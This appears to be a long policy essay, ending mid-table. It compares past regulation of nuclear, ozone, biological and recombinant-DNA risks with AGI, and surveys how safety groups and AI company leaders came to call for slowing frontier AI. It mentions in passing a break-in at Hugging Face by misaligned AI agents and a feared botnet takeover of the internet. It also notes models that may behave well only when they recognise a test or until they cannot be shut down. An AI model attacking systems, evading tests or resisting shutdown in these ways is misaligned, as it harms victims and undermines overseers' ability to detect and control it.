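The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, but they promise to work towards disarmament. Every other member agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons, gets help with civilian nuclear technology and opens its nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to weapons.

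Far fewer countries have built the bomb than people once expected. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, up from four at the time. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine. Three of them, India, Pakistan and Israel, are outside the treaty. North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, and no country has managed to produce a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's inspections. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

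Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, and countries that don't want the bomb lose little by joining the NPT. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In the most careful study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They put the yearly chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. At those rates, the chance of a country trying to get the bomb within ten years would be about 11% for a member and 50% for a non-member. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the two groups may have differed in a way the comparison missed, but the difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

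The inspections have gaps. Iraq, an NPT member, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. The conference was the third NPT review in a row to end without agreement.

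The treaty has also done much less about the countries that already had the bomb. The nine nuclear powers still own about 12,000 warheads, and New START, which limited the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, according to Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

A more ambitious plan had failed earlier. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other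 countries from getting nuclear weapons.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest success. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. The first limits were modest, and governments tightened them into a phase-out as the evidence and the substitutes improved. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could expect to sell the replacements too. DuPont, the largest, endorsed international limits in 1986.

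Countries have since ended more than 99% of the production and consumption of the controlled substances, according to the United Nations' weather agency (WMO, 2025). The agency expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. A scientist quoted in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) thinks that if emissions had continued at the rates of the 1970s and early 1980s, they would have destroyed almost the whole ozone layer by the middle of this century.

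Cheating on the treaty can be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. The treaty is weaker where it allows exemptions. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that the ozone layer could take up to a decade longer to recover, partly because of emissions from feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories are still allowed to use to make other products.

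### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering* (Baum and Wilson, 2013) mentions Soviet efforts to engineer a highly virulent anthrax that antibiotics couldn't treat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the authorities blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

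The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) notes that negotiations to add a verification system failed in the early 2000s and that the convention's support unit had a staff of three. The body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention had about 500 staff and an annual budget of about €70 million. By July 2023, its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical stockpile that members had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, so the declarations were incomplete.

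Inspections probably explain only part of the contrast. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, but it can grow a biological one from a single vial, in equipment that also makes vaccines. Inspectors might therefore have missed much of the Soviet programme even with full legal access.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

The biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 were worried about a danger that nobody had observed. They had learned to move genes between species, and some feared that bacteria carrying tumour virus genes might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University had asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and they apparently did. At Asilomar about 140 people, mostly scientists, agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened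 bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines, which bound only the researchers the agency funded, but companies generally followed them too.

The institutes began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. Nobody has traced an outbreak to this research, and the rules didn't stop the technology. According to Wilson, by 2011 genetically engineered varieties covered 94% of the land planted with soybeans in the United States.

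That is a good record on both safety and progress, but the guidelines may not deserve the credit, because the experiments may never have been dangerous. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet programme was growing. Biologists have since done riskier work despite the habit of caution. In 2011 scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air. The natural virus had killed about 60% of people with reported infections.

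### What caution costs in medicine

Countries regulate medicines mainly through their own laws, but medicines provide the best-documented debate about the drawbacks of safety rules. From 1957, companies in many countries sold a sedative called thalidomide, which caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies. The United States avoided almost all of this harm because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug without better evidence. In 1962 Congress went further and required companies to prove in controlled trials that a new drug worked.

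In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before this law to about 16 after it, and he concluded that patients had lost more from missing treatments than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962, that other countries had seen one too, and that many of the missing drugs would have been worth little.

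Drug regulators have a reason to err on the side of delay. If they approve a harmful drug, its victims can be identified, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. An AGI regulator would have the same incentive, and the delayed benefits might include medicines. However, a drug harms only the people who take it and sometimes, as with thalidomide, their unborn children, and regulators can withdraw it. A system that might kill everyone warrants more caution, though how much more depends on how likely that is. Drug regulators also have an accepted test, the controlled trial, while an AGI regulator would have to invent one.

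### Conditions for success

The table rates the international cases and the recombinant DNA guidelines on six conditions that plausibly make restraint easier. The ratings are rough, and the last column previews the discussion of AGI.

| Condition | Ozone | Nuclear (NPT) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Recombinant DNA | AGI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | No | No | At first | Yes, at the frontier |
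| Detectable inputs or emissions | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes, for now |
| Available substitutes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Visible harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Low military value | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Consent of those regulated | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Not in Moscow | Yes | Divided |
| Result | Success | Partial success | Partial success | Failed to stop the Soviet programme | No known outbreak | |

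The ozone treaty meets every condition, so the other cases are better evidence of which ones matter. Recombinant DNA research had no inspectors and no visible victims, but the scientists wanted the rules. The NPT limits a very valuable weapon, and it has held up fairly well because the bomb requires materials that inspectors can measure. The biological convention had no way to detect violations, and the country that mattered most was unwilling to obey it. A rule seems to need either people who are willing to obey it or a good chance of catching those who aren't.

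Rivalry between great powers makes both harder to get. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 cases since the First World War and finds that agreements were more likely to fail when they set national limits on rival great powers. Agreements between such rivals also did worse if they delegated no authority to an outside body. That is a reason to include an independent inspectorate in any AI agreement between the United States and China, although the two governments might refuse one.

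### How AGI compares

AGI is easiest to regulate through its producers and inputs. A handful of American and Chinese companies train the most capable models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that AI chips, like nuclear material, are expensive and countable and come from a concentrated supply chain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI, because they combine legal obligations with verification and an institution with authority over both.

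The comparison with nuclear weapons is likely to get worse with time. A bomb needs about as much enriched uranium as it did in 1970, whereas AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and the supply of chips is growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that even if two countries paused, the later one of them cheated, the faster it could catch up with the frozen frontier, because it would have more computing power by then. Inspectors would have less time to detect cheating each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a scheme that would also restrict research into more capable AI and into training across scattered computers, since both could undermine the monitoring. The NPT's inspectors count nuclear materials but don't restrict physicists' research.

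AGI has only partial substitutes. If governments stopped more powerful models, people could keep using existing ones, and specialised systems could still help to find new drugs. But a refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, while these systems would lack AGI's attraction, which is that it could do almost any job. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers AI that might multiply economic output many times over, and notes that there are hardly any historical examples of governments regulating a technology that could raise output even tenfold.

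The harm from AI is only partly visible. The break-in at Hugging Face gave legislators a concrete incident, but AI has caused nothing like Hiroshima, and no instrument measures the risk of losing control of it the way satellites measure ozone. People can disagree about whether the same incident makes extinction more likely.

AGI clearly fails the military-value criterion, since the American armed forces are under orders to adopt AI quickly. The NPT suggests that an agreement is still possible, but that treaty let the leading powers keep their weapons. A similar bargain on AGI would keep other countries out of the race but leave the United States and China in it. A treaty that froze an American lead would also invite the objection that defeated the Baruch Plan. An agreement becomes more likely if both governments come to believe that an uncontrolled AGI would kill their own people no matter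 who built it, because they would then share a vulnerability of the kind that preceded the NPT.

Many employees and several chief executives of AI companies favour pacing development, but President Trump and the heads of Nvidia and Meta play down the danger. The biologists asked for limits before an industry depended on their work. AI companies have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars, so accepting limits would cost them far more.

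Overall, AGI looks more like the nuclear case than the ozone one. The main difficulty may be how long it takes to set up the institutions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, and quotes an estimate that comparable institutions for AI might also take "years or decades".

### A few cases and a disputed danger

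These comparisons are weak statistical evidence. The table has only five cases, while six conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways. Anyone who knows how the cases turned out can also find conditions that fit them. Even for the NPT, which has 191 parties and decades of data, researchers disagree about how much the treaty itself achieved.

The conclusion also depends on which cases are chosen. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes how writers on AI cite different precedents. One uses the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, while another uses aviation and atomic energy. A list that starts from successful treaties will make regulation look easy. Rhodes and Kemp started from hazards, ranging from asteroids to nuclear war, and found that international law covers nuclear weapons and climate change, but usually inadequately and often without clear means of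 enforcement. Sotala and Yampolskiy were right that states have regulated many technologies, but their word "successfully" is too strong for most of the dangerous ones.

Hatz replies to critics of the nuclear comparison that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. One especially important difference is that negotiators on AGI would first have to agree that the danger exists. The diplomats who negotiated the NPT already knew what a nuclear weapon was and what it had done to two cities, so they could concentrate on who would be allowed to have one and how to verify compliance.

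Only the biologists of 1975 faced a similar dispute, and they could settle much of it by experiment. They worked with weakened bacteria in sealed rooms, found less danger than they had feared, and loosened the rules. Tests on a confined AI are less reassuring because the AI may behave differently once people can no longer shut it down.

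## Where do safety organisations stand now, and what changed their minds?

MIRI, which published Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey in 2013, now wants the United States and China to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. It expects one built with present methods to end in catastrophe, so it doesn't think people should build one to find out who is right about the danger. In 2001 it had argued that no agreement to prevent superintelligence could work.

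### From research to a halt

The survey's mild support for regulation was its authors' opinion, and MIRI's work stayed technical for another decade. Bourgon (2024) recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute turned in 2013 to Agent Foundations, the mathematical theory of how highly capable agents reason and pursue goals, and in 2017 moved to research that involved more engineering. Both lines of research were forms of selective support.

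In December 2020 Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky saw no way out "through hard work alone". ChatGPT and GPT-4 then impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

The public's reaction also surprised MIRI, but pleasantly. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and for a week the article was the most visited page on the magazine's site. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, warned publicly about the danger. At a Senate forum that year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon,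 attended and wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

During 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that it did so because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt, Bourgon wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. The communications team was less flexible. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the objective as "Shut it Down" and argued that nothing less would prevent disaster.

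In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a draft agreement for the United States and China to sign first. In its *Summary* of the draft, MIRI doesn't expect them to sign straight away. They might begin by promising not to attack each other's critical infrastructure with AI, then set up secure channels between officials, and later test verification methods together. The White House has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline resembles an early stage of MIRI's plan, though it is far short of a halt.

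### The arguments of 2001, reconsidered

Yudkowsky's main argument against delay was that faster computers would let less careful people build an AGI. MIRI still worries about this, and its draft would restrict some research as well as large training runs. But it no longer treats the spread of computing power as uncontrollable. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. MIRI has also become much less confident that careful researchers will solve the problem quickly, so it values extra time more than it did in 2001.

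Yudkowsky had also feared that Congress would require the wrong design. A halt avoids this problem at first, because officials can forbid a training run without a theory of what an AGI should want. The problem returns when they must decide whether to end the halt. Bourgon concedes that regulators might find it hard to tell when further progress had become safe. Soares suggests working on enhancing human intelligence, or on simulating whole human brains, because the risks are lower and success is easier to recognise. One reader of Bourgon's post replied that such technologies seemed many decades away, in which case the halt might have to last for decades too.

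MIRI has changed its mind least about how hard a worldwide ban would be. Bourgon writes that policy work seems "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knows of seems even less likely to succeed. Yudkowsky had recommended comparing policies in this way in 2001, but hadn't done so consistently with regulation.

MIRI still believes that one unsafe superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. In 2001 it expected a ban to fail for this reason, but now it argues that a ban should therefore be worldwide. Which conclusion is right depends on whether governments can detect and stop the last few violators, which is still uncertain.

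The reversal therefore depends heavily on MIRI's pessimism about technical research. Someone who thought alignment research had an even chance of success would have little reason to abandon it for a plan that its own supporters consider very unlikely to work, but might still want a law that gave researchers more time.

MIRI had little evidence in 2023 for its hopes about public opinion, but they have held up fairly well. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites figures showing that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin still expects a strong bill to be difficult to pass, mainly because of the president's veto.

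### Other organisations outside the companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now also asks for a longer stop. In March 2023 it called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 it organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". The later demand has no time limit but covers less, since it would allow a lot of AI that the 2023 letter would have paused. It does not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed or the public had accepted the risk. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, also wants an international treaty to pause the most powerful systems until people can build them safely.

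Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to letting regulators approve models one at a time because, they argue, neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Approval could then amount to "safety-washing", with companies continuing dangerous work under an official stamp. This is a good argument against relying on approval alone, but even an imperfect test may catch some dangerous models, and governments might accept testing long before they accepted a halt.

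In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, explored a conditional stop in *Coordinated Pausing*. The paper proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause some of their work if a model fails. Other developers would then pause similar work. This scheme avoids stopping everybody because of a theoretical danger, but it depends on tests that reveal the danger in time.

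*Coordinated Pausing* also reports a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues. They invited 92 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of these, 98% agreed at least somewhat that AGI labs should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% thought that labs should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" ones.

These percentages show little about support for regulation. Someone could agree with both statements about what companies should do and still oppose any law requiring it. Respondents could also interpret "sufficiently dangerous" differently. Someone who would pause over a model that gave modest help to hackers could give the same answer as someone who would pause only when extinction seemed close. The sample is also small, and the responses predate the incidents that changed several people's minds in 2026.

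METR, which helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, mostly evaluates AI systems and developers' safety practices instead of campaigning for a particular law. Its findings affect the debate, though, and some proposals would give evaluators like METR a legal role. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has preferred short public statements that people who favour different policies can sign. In 2023 it published one asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* reports that CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, said it was not too early to set up guardrails and institutions. Hughes and Wilson had made the same case for starting early, but by the time Hendrycks made it, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the statement too.

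Wiblin favours passing whatever both parties will accept. He suggests strengthening export controls and requiring companies to protect their model weights from Chinese theft before they train more powerful models. If enough legislators agree, he would add whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports. None of these measures alone would stop a superintelligence. But better security and export controls could give American developers more room to slow down, and Wiblin thinks export controls would also strengthen the American position in any treaty talks with China.

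Some researchers do not think AI needs exceptional restrictions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They opposed restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, which they thought would be hard to enforce and would make everyone depend on those developers. They preferred gathering better evidence about risks and building resilience, which means strengthening defences against attacks and accidents no matter who has the technology.

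The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this view because the agents could attack a company without society adopting them first. But it hurt nobody and cost little, and better defences at Hugging Face might have prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest if AI can speed up its own development inside a few laboratories, because slow adoption elsewhere would then offer no protection.

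### What company staff have asked for

People who work for frontier developers know more about the newest models than outsiders do. But many own shares in the company they are warning about, and they may want it to stay ahead of its rivals, so their views are less independent than those of MIRI or GovAI.

Employees took a public position in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, includes 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

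The employees' letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the tools for doing so don't exist. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories wanted the government's help because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI endorsed this, but wrote that the need to pace AI might come "at some point in the future", as Mowshowitz also records. The letter is good evidence that many employees thought a slowdown might become necessary, but it doesn't show how many wanted one in July.

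Some staff have gone further. In September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), two Anthropic safety researchers largely confirm his account of what their colleagues believe. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead.

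These are the motives in models of an AI race, and they make a common rule more attractive than a promise by one company. But neither researcher proposed a particular rule. Hubinger also considered the risk from existing models low, and worried about superintelligence arising through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. A law about how companies release finished models would do little to reduce that risk.

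### Amodei's change of mind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved towards stricter rules in several steps. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that require developers to disclose how they manage risk. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency, and proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for aircraft. In September he called for a slower pace.

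Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the September call in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

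He still thinks the pause that FLI proposed in 2023 made little sense. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes that safety researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two. He thus addresses what researchers can learn during a delay, which Yudkowsky neglected in his 2001 argument. His view also implies that the timing of a slowdown matters, because waiting until models are informative makes the time more useful but leaves less of it before they become dangerous.

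On 30 November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments that also cover training and internal use, compulsory testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model may help develop its successors, and a limit on capabilities that rises only as safeguards improve. The government could block training or release if a developer exceeded that limit. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that he wants to cut off China's supply of chips and chipmaking equipment so that American companies can be careful. He opposes a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible.

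Andrew Yoon, of the safety nonprofit CivAI, called the waiting period too short, and some arithmetic supports him. If the waiting period were the only source of delay, developers would have to hold back four successive models for 90 days each, or six for 60 days each, to gain one of Amodei's extra years. They could also continue other research during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter. The limit on capabilities could add much more delay, but only if regulators set it strictly and know how to measure both the danger and the safeguards.

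VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that other company leaders spoke out on the same day. A copy of their column, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and wanted developers to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. These proposals are vaguer than Amodei's, and none of the three supports a permanent ban.

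### Regulatory capture from two directions

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that protect them from competition. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told them to "go ahead" and slow down, arguing that they led everyone else and so needed nobody's permission. He suspected them of wanting to form a cartel and of seeking an approval process that would replace their liability for harmful products.

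He has a point about permission. Amodei has since postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a company can easily reverse a voluntary delay, and each has to worry about what the other will do. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. If the two companies agreed on limits privately, they might break antitrust law, which is one reason Amodei wants the government involved.

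In November Sacks objected that large developers could absorb the fixed costs of regulation and small ones could not. But a rule that covered only the most capable models would cost a small company little or nothing. Safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, however, so exempting them would leave part of the danger in place. The complaint about liability doesn't apply to the November proposals, which would keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules.

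Charlie Bullock, policy director at the legal research group LawAI, suspects Anthropic of wanting rules that are too weak. He agrees with many of the November proposals, but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was a very different draft in October. That draft would block a model only if it threatened over $1 billion in harm (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026).

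| Issue | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's proposals, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government may block a model | If it threatens more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | If its capabilities pass set limits without matching safeguards |
| State laws | The federal law overrides some of them | States may adopt stricter rules |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | None, by Bullock's account | 60 to 90 days |

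Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait itself, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. The difference may be reasonable, because a law would delay Anthropic's rivals too. But the October draft would not have imposed the longer wait on anyone. Bullock suggested testing Amodei's sincerity by writing the bill he described and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports that bill.

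Sacks and Bullock both accuse Anthropic of bending regulation in its own favour. If Sacks is right, Congress should regulate less or exempt small firms more carefully, but if Bullock is right, it should pass a stricter law than the company's lobbyists want. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to examine the rule closely, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad for everyone else.

Trust in Anthropic had already fallen among some of its former allies. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published the statement that calls it "not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes Tegmark, one of the signatories, who accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about self-improving AI in public while telling investors it was a competitive advantage. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not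 a safe AI company?*, CAIS also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken bills in California and New York, and criticised it for dropping its promise to pause.

The signatories, who included Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, were a mix of people who want faster AI development and people who want to slow it down. Their agreement about Anthropic's conduct is therefore weak evidence of which law they would support. It does suggest that a government shouldn't rely on a company's reputation for safety when deciding what to require.

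### Should researchers campaign at all?

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the move into politics. In a note in Bourgon's post, one dissenter accepted a short-term push for regulation but argued that research is what MIRI does best in the longer term. The dissenter expected little regulatory success within one to three years and wanted technical work that officials and company leaders could use, such as safety standards based on sound measurements. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical research.

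That second drawback is real if researchers and campaigners come from the same small pool. Bourgon answers that technical work won't have time to succeed unless policy slows AI down first. This makes sense for MIRI, given its forecasts, but not everyone has to make the same choice. An engineer who is good at interpreting models may contribute little as a lobbyist, and a lawyer who joins LawAI isn't leaving technical work to do so.

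Researchers who campaign may also lose credibility. Another reader asked why MIRI, if it wanted to persuade decision-makers, published its main arguments on internet forums instead of in peer-reviewed journals. Somebody replied that academic publishing takes much longer and that forum posts often reach officials anyway. Speed is a reasonable excuse for skipping journals when a warning is urgent, but a weaker one for arguments MIRI had been making for years.

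An evaluator has more to lose than a campaign group, because other people rely on its measurements. Sacks has already called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and said nobody should pretend it is independent. His complaint is about money and personal ties, so METR could answer it by disclosing those ties and publishing methods that others can check, but not by staying out of politics.

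Politicisation is another danger. Trump has described talk of AI's risks to humanity as a hoax meant to help China, and Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that AI leaders are becoming a political liability in Washington. If people come to associate safety with one party or a few unpopular executives, opponents may reject even sensible measures. So far voters haven't split along party lines. Wiblin notes that almost 80% of Republicans want to keep safety rules even if that slows progress, and that Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action. Researchers can help prevent such a split by working with both parties and staying separate from the companies' lobbying.

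Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues in Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that the campaign's talk of extinction draws attention away from present dangers, such as military AI that already helps to kill people. Some measures, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, would help with both kinds of danger, but a halt to superintelligence would not address weapons that armies already use.

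The most serious objection is that knowing about AI doesn't qualify anyone to write laws. Hibbard's happiness rule shows how badly a well-meaning scientist can go wrong. But legislators will write rules whether or not researchers take part, and company lobbyists will advise them. If a researcher knows that a test can't detect deception, for instance, she should tell a committee that plans to rely on it, even if she has no opinion on whether the remedy should be a licence, a fine or a ban.

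## Do disclosure duties and outside audits reduce the risk?

American state laws on frontier AI require the companies that train the most capable models to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. Illinois also requires an independent third party to audit developers' practices, and a bill in Congress would require this nationally. Legislators have mostly avoided deciding which tests an AI must pass.

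Disclosure duties are the most widespread kind of rule on catastrophic AI risk. They are also easy to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published a plan. It is harder to tell whether they reduce the risk, because a plan doesn't make a model safer unless someone notices what is wrong and someone with power acts on it.

### From a report to a decision

For disclosure to prevent a catastrophe, five things have to go right:

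1. The developer discovers that its model is dangerous. It may not, especially if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.
2. The developer reports the danger fully and in time. It may black out the important part, or the law may define incidents too narrowly.
3. An outsider with enough skill and access examines the evidence. Regulators may lack the staff, and auditors may want to keep the company as a client.
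4. The outsider concludes that the danger calls for action. Without an agreed limit, the company can reply that the risk is acceptable.
5. Somebody with the power to stop or change the project uses it. The regulator may have no such power, and the company's board may prefer to carry on.

If each of the five steps independently had an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. These figures are illustrative, but better audits would achieve little if nobody could act on them.

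Disclosure can also help before any outsider reads the safety plan. A company that has to publish its plan may prepare it more carefully, and may be embarrassed to abandon a safeguard it has promised. But embarrassment isn't a strong restraint. Under California's SB 53, a developer can weaken its plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, the month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

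### What the laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models that can do many kinds of task.

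The table compares these laws with the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, as introduced by two members of Congress in July 2026. The American entries come from GovBuddy's text of *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
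|---|---|---|---|---|
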